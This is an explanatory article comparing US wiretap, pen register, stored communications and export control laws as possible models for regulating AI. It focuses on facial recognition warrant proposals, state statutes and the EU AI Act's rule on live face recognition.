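# Whether wiretap, pen register and export control laws can serve as models for regulating AI

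## What wiretap, pen register and export control laws do

In the United States, wiretap, pen register and export control laws restrain the use or spread of powerful technology. The Wiretap Act of 1968 governs listening in on private communications. The pen register statute of 1986 governs recording who contacts whom, but not what they say. Export control law governs sending sensitive goods, software and know-how to foreigners. When legislators and officials face a new capability in artificial intelligence (AI), they often copy the structure or wording of one of these laws, or stretch the law itself to cover the capability. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether that works.

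These laws differ a good deal in whom the government must convince, and of what. To listen to a suspect's phone calls, a federal agent needs a judge's order. To get one, the government must explain under oath which crime it is investigating, which phone it wants to tap and why ordinary detective work won't do. By contrast, no judge had to approve the letter by which US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two commercial AI models on June 12, 2026. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to every destination and to all foreign nationals, because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy them. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to Bloomberg's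 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and the department later withdrew the restriction after a review with the company.

### From the warrant to the Wiretap Act

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A warrant requires probable cause, backed by an oath, and must precisely describe the place to search and the things to seize, a requirement called "particularity". Probable cause means facts solid enough that a reasonably cautious person would believe that someone has committed or is committing a crime. A neutral judge or magistrate decides whether the police have shown enough. If a court later finds a violation, it can keep the evidence out of the trial, which is called suppression.

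For almost forty years, none of this applied to wiretaps. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that agents who tapped a telephone line without entering the suspect's premises had not conducted a search. Congress banned intercepting and divulging calls in 1934. By 1967 some 36 states prohibited wiretapping, but 27 of them let the authorities do it with some kind of permission, according to *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court decision that led to a change in the law.

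Berger's case began with a bar owner who complained that state liquor agents had raided his premises because he would not pay a bribe. Prosecutors got an order under New York's eavesdropping statute to bug a lawyer's office for 60 days, used what they heard to get a second order for another office, and after about two weeks uncovered a conspiracy to buy liquor licences in which Berger was the go-between. Although a judge had approved both orders, the Court struck down the statute. It objected that police did not have to name a particular crime or describe the conversations they were after. One showing of probable cause authorised two months of listening, which the Court treated as a series of searches, and prosecutors could extend an order merely by showing that the extension was in the public interest. Officers could keep listening after they had heard what they were seeking. They did not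 have to notify the target or show any urgency that would excuse the secrecy, and they never had to account to the judge for what they had recorded.

In *Katz v. United States*, decided in December 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court considered narrow surveillance done without a warrant. FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth from which Katz was passing gambling information to Miami and Boston. They had investigated first, they recorded only while Katz was in the booth, and they took care to overhear nobody else. The majority dropped the old trespass test and accepted that a magistrate could have authorized this surveillance. It still reversed the conviction, because the restraint had been "imposed by the agents themselves, not by a judicial officer". The decision showed lawmakers how to write a valid wiretap law. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, remarked on how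 sharply it differed from *Berger*, which had seemed to put insuperable obstacles in the way of any such law.

Congress did so within about six months, enacting Title III of a large crime bill on June 19, 1968. Most people now call Title III the Wiretap Act.

### The Wiretap Act, feature by feature

The Wiretap Act, codified in *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024), combines a broad ban with a narrow exception. Section 2511 makes it a crime for anyone, including police, to intercept a communication. Section 2510 defines interception as using a device to acquire a communication's contents, which include its substance, purport or meaning. Federal law generally permits recording if one party to the conversation consents. Without any party's consent, officers need a wiretap order.

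Investigators can get a wiretap order only for crimes listed in § 2516, known as predicate offences. In 1968 Congress wrote of "certain major types of offenses", but the list has grown since. More than thirty later laws have amended the section, a few only to correct punctuation, and it now covers crimes from espionage and kidnapping to mail fraud, theft of medical products and, since 2018, any violation of the export control statute. A senior Justice Department official must approve a federal application before a judge sees it. Both limits are looser for "electronic communications", a category Congress added in 1986 that includes email and text messages, than for phone calls. Investigators can seek an order to intercept electronic communications for any federal felony, and any government attorney may authorize the application.

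Under section 2518 of the U.S. Code, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge must find probable cause to believe that a particular person is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed offence, that the wiretap will pick up communications about it, and that the phone line or place is linked to the offence or the suspect. The Act relaxes that last requirement for suspects who keep switching phones. The judge must also find that normal investigative methods have failed, look likely to fail, or would be too dangerous. An ordinary search warrant doesn't require this last finding, which is a large part of why lawyers regard a wiretap order as harder to get.

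Officers must stop intercepting once they have what the order was for, and no order can last more than thirty days. The drafters plainly had *Berger* in mind when they set these limits. Each extension is also limited to thirty days and requires a new application and the same findings, but the Act does not limit the number of extensions. Every order must also require minimization, the duty to limit what officers collect beyond the order's purpose. For example, an agent who hears the suspect's daughter discussing homework should stop recording. If the conversation is in code or a foreign language and no expert is available, officers may minimize afterwards. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death, specially designated officers can start without an order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours.

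The judge must also have a notice served on the people named in the order within ninety days after the wiretap stops, telling them that the order existed and whether officers intercepted anything. The government can postpone the notice by showing good cause. The judge decides whether to notify other people who were recorded. The recordings go to the judge, who seals them, and nobody may destroy them for ten years.

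A person who discovers an unlawful wiretap has two main remedies: suppression of the evidence under §§ 2515 and 2518(10), and a civil suit under § 2520. The exclusion rule covers only "wire or oral" communications, which in practice means the human voice. Congress did not extend the rule to email when it brought email under the Act in 1986, so a defendant whose email the police intercepted in breach of the statute can get it excluded only by showing that they also breached the Constitution. In a civil suit, the court may usually award the victim's losses plus the violator's profits or, if greater, a statutory sum of $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is more. It may add punitive damages where appropriate. Good-faith reliance on a court order is a complete defence. In 2001 Congress excluded the United States from suits under § 2520 and created a separate, narrower claim for wilful violations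 by the government.

Section 2519 of the Act also requires judges to report every wiretap order they grant or refuse, and prosecutors to report how many people were overheard, how much of the conversation was incriminating, what the operation cost, and how many arrests, suppression motions and convictions followed. The federal courts' administrative office sends Congress the totals each June. Since 2000, the reports have also had to state how often officers encountered encryption.

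Unlike the other rules, § 2512 bans a type of device. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, sell, possess or advertise a device when one knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, even if nobody ever uses it. Phone companies and government agencies may have such equipment in the normal course of their work. An ordinary tape recorder is not covered because it has many other uses.

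### Weaker orders and a secret court

A pen register was originally a machine that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim had begun to receive threatening calls, and police asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers their suspect dialled from home. The Supreme Court held that they didn't need a warrant because callers give those numbers to the company and cannot expect them to stay private. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a business. The Court has since narrowed the doctrine.

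*Smith* left the protection of dialled numbers to legislators, and Congress provided limited protection in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The same act removed the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication from the Wiretap Act's definition of contents. To collect that information, the new pen register statute required an order that was much easier to get than a wiretap order. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for an order for a pen register* and the section that follows it, the prosecutor certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The court "shall enter" the order if it finds that the prosecutor has done so, and the judge has no facts to weigh. An order lasts up to sixty days and can be renewed on another certificate. It stays sealed, and the phone company may not tell the customer unless the court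 permits it. The statute contains neither a suppression rule nor a right to sue. Congress later extended it well beyond the telephone.

The 1986 law also included the Stored Communications Act, which covers messages and records stored by service providers and protects them to different degrees depending on the type of data. Police need a warrant for the contents of messages stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, the text requires only a subpoena or a lesser court order, with notice to the customer, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have generally insisted on one since. To get logs and other non-content records, police need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an investigation. A subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's approval, is enough for a subscriber's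 name, address and payment details. Customers can sue over violations, but the Act does not bar evidence obtained in violation of it from court.

Surveillance for national security follows separate rules. The Wiretap Act originally contained a paragraph disclaiming any limit on the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence. Congress removed it in 1978, when it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and created a secret court of federal district judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The government usually appears there alone. For electronic surveillance, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which is not the same as showing that anyone has committed a crime. Targets normally learn of the surveillance only if the government intends to use the evidence in a legal proceeding. But an applicant for FISA's version of the pen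 register order must disclose information that might undercut the request, which the ordinary pen register statute does not require.

### Export licensing

Export control law leaves it to an agency to decide what companies can send abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers a long set of regulations on goods, software and "technology", which here means know-how.

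The first step is to determine whether export control rules cover a program. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover, with some exemptions, any item in the United States, any item of US origin wherever it is, and many foreign products made with US technology. The main exemption is for published software and know-how, which the public can get and pass on without restriction, for instance from a library or an open website. Results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish are also exempt, until someone decides to keep them proprietary. However, some encryption software remains controlled even after it is published online, as do files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

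If the rules do apply, the company looks the program up on the Commerce Control List. The program's classification number and destination country determine whether the company needs a licence to export it. Anything not on the list is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 items can be exported without a licence.

Export controls can reach most products, including those on no control list, because a second set of rules depends on who will receive the item and what they will use it for. One of these end-use and end-user controls is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added another, § 744.22. It requires a licence for any item that the exporter knows is going to a military intelligence body of China, Russia,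 Venezuela or certain other states, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

The same section allows BIS to tell a particular company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence because the risk of diversion is too high. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes the usual letter as a confidential notice about named trading partners with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, often followed by a public rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay from the same month, says the Anthropic letter used this power and cited § 744.22. It calls that section an odd choice for an order covering foreigners of every nationality.

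Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* definition (§ 734.13), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* section adds that a release happens when inspection reveals the technology to the foreign person, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. The dispute over the June 2026 letter was about whether a chatbot's answer releases technology in either of these ways.

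A company that objects to an export control decision has few ways to challenge it in court. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people sue federal agencies. The exemption covers the Act's requirement of public notice before new rules and its chapter on judicial review. The 1979 export statute had a similar exemption. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but it cannot bring the common claim that an agency's decision was arbitrary. It does get a hearing before the department imposes a civil fine.

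### Acts, data and tools

| Law | What triggers it | Who decides | Standard of proof | Remedy for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap order (1968) | Intercepting the contents of a communication without consent | A judge | Probable cause, plus a finding that other methods have failed or would fail | Prison, civil suits; suppression for voice only |
| Device ban (1968) | Making, selling, possessing or advertising equipment primarily useful for secret interception | Nobody in advance; a jury afterwards | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, seizure of the device |
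| Foreign intelligence order (1978) | Electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States | A secret court of federal judges | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Prison, civil suits, suppression |
| Pen register order (1986) | Recording who contacts whom | A judge, who must grant a proper request | The government's certification of relevance | Fine or up to a year in prison |
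| Stored Communications Act (1986) | Obtaining messages or records from a provider | A judge, or the investigators themselves for a subpoena | Probable cause for recent messages, less for records | Civil suits |
| Export licence (2018 Act) | Sending a controlled item abroad, releasing technology to a foreign national, or supplying a barred user | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | The agency's own judgement of risk | Fines, prison, loss of export privileges |

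These laws also regulate different things. The wiretap order regulates an act, interception, whatever equipment the officer uses. The rules in the pen register statute and the Stored Communications Act depend mainly on the kind of data, so the same investigator on the same case must meet a high standard to get the words of a message and a low one to get the time it was sent. The device ban and the control list regulate a tool. Their appeal is that they apply before anybody has done harm with it, but they depend on someone being able to say what the tool is for. End-use controls fall in between because they restrict a tool only for certain users.

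AI does not fit neatly under these headings. A program that transcribes a live phone call does something the 1968 Congress would have recognised, but one that infers a person's illness from years of lawfully collected records intercepts nothing. A general-purpose model can do both, along with many unrelated tasks, so a test of what it is "primarily useful" for may have no good answer.

People hold roughly four views on using these laws as models for AI regulation. Some think legislators should copy the wiretap order and require a judge's approval before anyone uses AI for certain high-risk purposes. Others think much of this regulation needs no new legislation, because courts can apply the existing wiretap and pen register laws to AI tools. A third group would follow export licensing and the device ban, and license or prohibit the dangerous capability itself, regardless of the user's intent.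 A fourth thinks the old laws fit AI too badly to borrow from, and that Congress should write a new statute.

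## The case for requiring a judge's approval for high-risk AI uses

Supporters of a wiretap-style order for face recognition argue that, like a phone tap, it is used without the target's knowledge, captures many people whom nobody suspects, and does harm that is hard to undo. A court can later keep evidence out of a trial, but it can't make the police forget who went to a clinic or a protest. Supporters therefore want someone outside the police to approve the tool before officers use it, as the Supreme Court required for electronic eavesdropping in *Katz*.

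Legislators have tried requiring a judge's approval mainly for face recognition software, which measures a face in one image and looks for the closest match among others. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a year-long Georgetown Law investigation based on more than 100 public records requests, found that police could search a network that held photos of more than half of American adults.

*Written Testimony of Professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson* (2019), which the law professor gave to a House committee, warns that police could learn who buys guns by putting a camera outside a gun show, or frighten undocumented immigrants away from treatment by putting one outside an emergency room. Ferguson compares searching for a face with using a "Stingray", a device that finds one phone by sifting the signals of others nearby. The Justice Department tells its agents to get a probable-cause warrant before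 using a Stingray because it also picks up signals from those other phones. A camera looking for one suspect likewise has to scan everyone who walks past.

Ferguson wanted Congress to act because courts, deciding one case at a time, were "chasing an accelerating train". But the testimony also points to a limit of the warrant model. Advance approval suits a search for a particular person, but it offers little protection against software that identifies whole crowds, because a judge can't find probable cause against everyone on a street.

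Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, defended court approval as a middle course at an event recorded in Brookings Institution's *How to Build Guardrails for Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Coons thought the debate was stuck between letting police use facial recognition however they liked and banning it completely. He argued that a ban would stop the technology from improving while other countries pressed ahead. Mike Lee acknowledged that many people might prefer a moratorium. Nicol Turner Lee, a Brookings fellow, asked what would happen to the data once the surveillance ended, since people's faces don't change much. Coons agreed that limits on keeping data had to be part of the answer.

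### A wiretap statute rewritten for faces

The Center on Privacy & Technology's *Model Face Recognition Legislation* (2016), which accompanied the Georgetown investigation, closely follows the Wiretap Act, in places word for word. It would require a prosecutor to get a court order before searching driver's licence and other ID photos, which mostly show people the police have never arrested. But an officer with reasonable suspicion of a felony could compare a suspect's picture with mugshots without going to a judge.

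To issue that order, the judge must find probable cause linking the person in the picture to a crime listed in § 2516(1) or (2), the Wiretap Act's provisions on federal and state offences. Because the model act borrows the list by cross-reference, any crime that Congress adds for wiretaps would automatically become grounds for a face search. The model act omits § 2516(3), the looser rule for email.

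The sworn application also follows the wiretap application, including the "full and complete statement" about whether other investigative methods have failed. The model act adds mugshot searches to those methods, so police would normally search photos of people with an arrest record before searching everyone else's.

The particularity requirement took more reworking. Wiretap applicants can identify a phone line, and often a suspect, but police run a face search because they don't have a name. So the order has to list the photos officers will search with and the databases they will search, and it forbids them to use any other photo. Officers have seven days to run the search.

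The model act is much stricter about live cameras. Officers could look only for people on an "emergency watchlist", each linked by probable cause to a crime that puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. At the federal level, only the senior Justice Department officials who can approve wiretap applications could apply for an order. The judge would have to find that other methods won't work and that there is an emergency. An order would last seven days, compared with thirty for a wiretap, and each extension would require the same findings. In an emergency, police could start without an order, but they would have to apply for one within 12 hours, instead of the 48 allowed for a wiretap, and destroy what they found if they didn't get it.

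The drafters also proposed stiffer penalties for breaking the rules. Courts would exclude the results of an unlawful search, and any evidence derived from them, from every kind of proceeding. Victims could sue for $500 a day or $50,000, five times the wiretap figures, and good-faith reliance on a court order would remain a complete defence. Judges would report in January, prosecutors in March and the courts' administrative office in June, as they do for wiretaps.

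Other provisions of the model act have no precedent in wiretap law. Police would have to audit their searches every year and submit the software to independent tests for accuracy and for differences by race, sex and age. Congress had less reason to worry about misidentification in 1968, since a recording of a suspect's phone call is rarely of the wrong person. The model act drops the notice that judges send to people named in a wiretap order and relies instead on signs at driver licensing offices. It also includes a replacement sentence for legislators who want to ban the practice.

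### The bills that followed

Coons and Lee's bill addressed a much smaller part of the problem. According to Legilist's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019), it would have required federal agencies, with some exceptions, to get a court order before using face recognition for "ongoing surveillance". Surveillance would have counted as ongoing only if officers tracked someone for more than 72 hours. The target could have asked a court to suppress the results.

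Lee defended the 72-hour threshold by pointing to two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers followed a car by GPS for 28 days, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that they had crossed the constitutional line well before then. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, and the Court held that it needed a warrant. Neither decision said exactly when tracking becomes a search. Coons called 72 hours an opening position, and Lee suggested that the choice of number was somewhat arbitrary.

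The number matters less than the bill's failure to cover one-time identifications, which police could have made of any number of people without approval. Ferguson had told Congress months earlier that matching one picture against a government photo database was probably the most common police use, and that the Supreme Court was unlikely to find it unconstitutional. So the bill would have required approval only where the Constitution probably requires it already. Lee answered that Congress had to start somewhere and could proceed piece by piece. The bill was dead by the end of 2020, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

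The Minnesota Senate's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2025* (2025) repeats a 2023 bill of the same name and keeps its 72-hour threshold for both live tracking and searches of old footage. The bill would become part of chapter 626A, the state's wiretap law, and would allow orders only for crimes that could justify a wiretap in Minnesota. Orders would last up to thirty days, and courts could extend them. In an emergency, officers could begin without an order and apply for one within 48 hours. The bill went to the judiciary committee in February 2025.

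The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 4695, draws on the Georgetown text and makes much of it stricter. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has sponsored versions since 2022, when the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2022) described the aim as limiting the technology to "only necessary cases". Police would need an order even to search mugshots. The bill uses the federal definition of a serious violent felony, which includes murder and kidnapping but not ordinary fraud, instead of the list of crimes in wiretap law. It would ban tracking people through live or stored video, running face recognition on body camera images, and using it to enforce immigration law. Anyone arrested after a search would receive the order, the pictures the police used and the full ranked list of possible matches. States and cities that substantially failed to comply would lose 15%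 of a federal policing grant the following year.

The emergency clause in H.R. 4695 is weaker than the Georgetown clause it copies. Georgetown's version required both immediate danger to life or limb and too little time to get an order. H.R. 4695 joins the two conditions with "or". Read literally, it would cover an emergency that endangers nobody, provided a judge couldn't act in time. The prosecutor would still have to apply within 12 hours and explain the emergency in an affidavit. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* describes the newer Surveillance Accountability Act, which would extend a warrant requirement to the analysis of biometric data generally.

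### What the states enacted

Congress has passed none of these bills. Several states have passed their own laws, but most of them require less than the Georgetown draft.

Washington's law comes closest to the Coons and Lee proposal, but it has no 72-hour threshold. The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* chapter requires state and local agencies to get a warrant before using the technology to follow a person through public places, identify people in real time, or track someone persistently. They don't need a warrant to compare a single photo with a stored gallery. For missing and dead people, the chapter allows an order much like a pen register order, in which an officer certifies that the information is relevant and the court may approve the search if it agrees.

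Massachusetts regulates ordinary photo searches, which Washington does not, but it requires less than a warrant. Police need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the information is relevant and material to an investigation, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions*. This relevance test makes the order closer to a pen register order than to a warrant, although here the judge has facts to weigh. The wording closely matches the Stored Communications Act's order for records, which the Supreme Court found inadequate for phone location data in *Carpenter*.

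The legislature had advanced stronger rules in 2020, but Governor Charlie Baker struck them out by amendment and later signed the weaker text, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) called the standard "an extremely low threshold", and POGO's *Testimony in Support of Massachusetts Legislation to Regulate Face Surveillance* warned of fishing expeditions. In the law's first two months, the state police received one request based on a court order, according to the state's public safety office, EOPSS. That request fell outside the statute because the police already knew who was in the picture. In October 2025 the judiciary committee backed the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), which would require a probable-cause warrant, limit searches to felonies and ban the analysis of video.

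Maine and Utah require something like the warrant's standard of proof for facial recognition searches, but not a judge's approval. Under the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* section, police need probable cause to believe that the unknown person in an image committed a serious crime, and they send the request to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles or the State Police. According to the Utah Legislature, the state's 2021 law requires a written request showing a "fair probability" that the person is connected to the crime. The Supreme Court uses the same phrase to explain probable cause. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that the law largely wrote down what the state's public safety department was already doing. A later Utah law on identifying people by monitoring an area normally requires a search warrant.

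Montana's 2023 law, which FindLaw reproduces, comes closest of these states' laws to a general warrant rule. Police need a warrant to use facial recognition to search for someone who probably committed a serious crime, or for a victim or witness of one. The Montana Legislature's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025) bans continuous scanning outright.

In Maryland, a legislator proposed a bill soon after the Georgetown report. The law that finally passed in 2024 does not require a judge's approval. It allows searches only for listed serious crimes and only against mugshots and licence photos, and a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause.

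| Law | Approval and standard | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (2020) | Judge; warrant for tracking and live identification, nothing for a single photo search | Urgent circumstances; relevance certificate for missing or dead people | In force since July 2021 |
| Massachusetts (2020) | Judge; specific facts showing relevance | Dead people; emergencies with a substantial risk of harm | In force; committee backed a warrant bill in October 2025 |
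| Maine (2021) | No judge; probable cause of a serious crime | Dead, missing or endangered people | Still in the state code in January 2026 |
| Utah (2021, expanded later) | No judge for photo searches, "fair probability"; search warrant for monitoring an area | For photo searches, people who can't identify themselves; for monitoring, authorized property and public safety threats | Photo search rule in the 2025 code, which also bars civil immigration use |
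| Montana (2023) | Judge; probable-cause warrant for serious crimes | Imminent threat, with a warrant within 24 hours; relevance certificate for missing or dead people | In the 2025 code |
| Maryland (2024) | No outside approval; listed crimes only | None comparable, since police need no order | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union (2024) | Court or independent authority; necessary and proportionate to a listed purpose | Urgent use, with a request within 24 hours | Applies since February 2025; each country must legislate to allow use |

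### Europe's rule for live face recognition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts instead from a prohibition. Article 5 bars police from using live face recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes, including murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

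Even then, paragraph 2 lets police use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, within limits of time, place and persons. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Under paragraph 3, a court, or an independent administrative body whose decisions bind the police, must approve each use in advance. It must find, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In a justified emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They cannot make a decision that harms someone based only on the system's output.

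The article also requires police to notify the national market regulator and the data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational details. Those authorities send yearly reports to the European Commission, which publishes totals. The article does not require anyone to notify the person the police were looking for, whereas US judges must notify the target after a wiretap.

Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, police may make live use of these systems only if their member state allows it, and the state can allow it for all or only some of the listed purposes. A state that does so must send its rules to the Commission within thirty days of adopting them. These provisions don't apply to Denmark, and mostly don't apply to Ireland, because of their opt-outs from EU justice policy. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings,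 with Budapest Pride the obvious target. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act, since joining a banned march is not one of the permitted purposes. Part of the dispute is whether Hungary's system works quickly enough to count as live. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, so that police can't evade the rule by waiting a few minutes.

### What legislators copied and what they left out

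Legislators easily reused the basic structure of the wiretap order. Most of these laws limit face recognition to serious crimes, though few use § 2516's own list of crimes, and Washington and Massachusetts set no such limit. Almost all have emergency clauses, but some are looser than the wiretap law's. In Massachusetts, police who search without an order in an emergency must document their reasons, but the statute doesn't require them to go to a judge afterwards.

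Washington, Massachusetts, Maine and Montana did not adopt wiretap law's rule that other methods must have failed first. The rule appears in the Georgetown text and in H.R. 4695, neither of which has become law. Even the Minnesota bill, which borrows so much else from wiretap law, omits it. The likely reason is that a face search takes so little effort. A wiretap ties up a team of agents for weeks, so investigators already have reason to leave it until last, whereas a face search takes seconds and is a natural first step. But that ease is also an argument for the rule, because nothing else discourages the police from searching everybody's licence photo first.

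Minimization is harder to apply to facial recognition. An agent on a wiretap can stop listening when the suspect's daughter comes on the line, but software can't find one face without comparing it with all the others. Police can limit only what they keep and share afterwards, and the Minnesota bill would require them to do so for everyone except the people named in the order. Washington merely requires agencies to report publicly whatever steps they take to avoid collecting too much.

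The states differ most on whether to suppress unlawfully obtained results. Maine does not require a judge's approval, but it makes such results inadmissible and orders officials to delete them. Washington and Massachusetts require a judge's approval but have no such clause, although the pending Massachusetts bill would add one. The Minnesota bill would exclude evidence unless the officer reasonably believed the search was lawful, and would allow no other court remedy for breaches of the statute alone. Without a suppression rule, a defendant has to rely on the Constitution, as with intercepted email. Ferguson thought a court would probably find no constitutional violation in a photo search of a government database. So if a Massachusetts officer skips the court order, the match may still be admissible at trial, even if the defence finds out.

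## The case for applying existing wiretap and pen register laws to AI

Some plaintiffs' lawyers and judges think wiretap law already prohibits companies from secretly analysing customers' phone calls with AI, so stopping this doesn't require a new statute. They argue that the law bans listening in without permission, whether a company uses software or a person with headphones. They also think courts can adapt faster than legislatures, because a judge can apply an old rule to new technology as soon as somebody sues. Congress, by contrast, has failed since 2019 to pass a warrant rule for face recognition.

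Judges and officials were stretching surveillance statutes long before chatbots existed, so there is plenty of history against which to check the case for applying them to AI. They have stretched the pen register law furthest.

### From phone lines to internet traffic

The 1986 statute defined a pen register as a device attached to a telephone line. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress replaced that definition with any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" about a wire or electronic communication, as long as it does not record the contents. The amendment brought email and web traffic under the law but did not change the standard of proof. Prosecutors could now obtain the addressing information for a person's email with the same certificate of relevance they had used to obtain lists of phone numbers.

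FISA's pen register provision uses the same definition. In 2004 the government persuaded a judge of the secret foreign intelligence court that the provision let the National Security Agency collect addressing data on email in bulk, including data on Americans under no suspicion. The public learned of the order in 2013, two years after the agency had ended the programme, and Congress barred bulk collection under the provision in 2015. Neither the new definition nor the relevance standard had limited how many people one order could cover, which hardly mattered when an order meant a machine on one suspect's phone line.

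For years, federal agents used pen register orders for stingrays, devices that imitate a cell tower so that nearby phones identify themselves. This extended the law even further beyond telephone lines, on the theory that a phone's reply to a tower is "signaling information". A magistrate judge in Texas refused such an application in 2012, and the Justice Department adopted its warrant policy in 2015. Lower courts still disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026).

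Brookings also gives figures that weaken the claim that courts are quick. The Supreme Court took more than nine years after the search to rule on thermal imaging, more than six to rule on GPS tracking in *Jones*, and more than seven to rule on phone location records in *Carpenter*. In 2026 the Court heard a case about a 2019 "geofence" warrant, which demands data on every phone near a certain place at a certain time. By then Google had changed its service so that it could no longer answer such warrants.

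### Silent video

Judges did better with silent video cameras, which the Wiretap Act does not cover. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), FBI agents had obtained a judge's approval for both microphones and cameras. The federal appeals court in Chicago refused to read the Act as covering the cameras, partly because Congress had defined surveillance broadly enough in FISA to include them but had not done so in the Wiretap Act. However, the court held that a video warrant that met the Act's main requirements would satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

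In *United States v. Mesa-Rincon* (1990), a Secret Service camera in a warehouse recorded men counterfeiting money and an unidentified man masturbating. The appeals court in Denver drew on the Wiretap Act, FISA and older eavesdropping cases to set five requirements for silent video surveillance. These requirements closely follow those for a wiretap order, including minimization, the failure of normal investigative methods and the thirty-day limit.

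In 1992, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, also required video warrants to meet specific Fourth Amendment standards. These decisions are probably the best evidence for relying on courts, because judges produced a workable rule for a very intrusive technology without help from Congress.

But the courts could borrow only the parts of the Wiretap Act they thought the Constitution required. The *Mesa-Rincon* court said that applying the rest would take legislation, so there is no list of predicate offences for silent video. In *Torres* it did not matter that the agents had failed to tell the judge whether a senior Justice Department official had approved the cameras. In a student paper, *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies*, Danielle Thompson points out that an officer who destroys silent footage without permission cannot face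 contempt under the Act, as one who destroys a sound recording can. The people on the footage also cannot claim the Act's fixed damages. A court that took the same approach to a new AI surveillance tool could require the equivalent of a wiretap order, but it could not create the Act's annual reporting requirement or its right to sue.

### The ageing of the 1986 Act

The Stored Communications Act has aged worse, because its categories are based on the computing of 1986. It distinguishes an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages, from a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for the public. Email at the time usually stayed on a central computer until the recipient dialled in and downloaded it. McCutcheon, writing in a Harvard journal, traces the Act's weaker protection for messages older than 180 days to the idea of abandoned property,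 by which the owner of a letter left unopened at the post office for a year probably no longer cares about it. People now leave their email with the provider indefinitely, and the Justice Department itself has recommended dropping the rule.

In *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (2014), the law professor Orin Kerr asked what Congress would write if it repealed the 1986 Electronic Communications Privacy Act and started again. The drafters had treated live wiretapping as the main threat because storage was expensive and companies kept little. Storage then became so cheap that providers kept almost everything, which in Kerr's view left the structure of the Act "exactly backwards". The providers' users had also become mostly foreign, which the drafters had not expected.

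Kerr proposed a single warrant requirement for the contents of communications, whether live or stored, and minimization for all contents that investigators obtain. Orders for other records would have to limit the number of users and the period covered, perhaps by counting "customer-hours", so investigators who wanted data on more people would get a shorter period for each. Warrant protection would depend on whether the user was in the United States, regardless of where the servers were.

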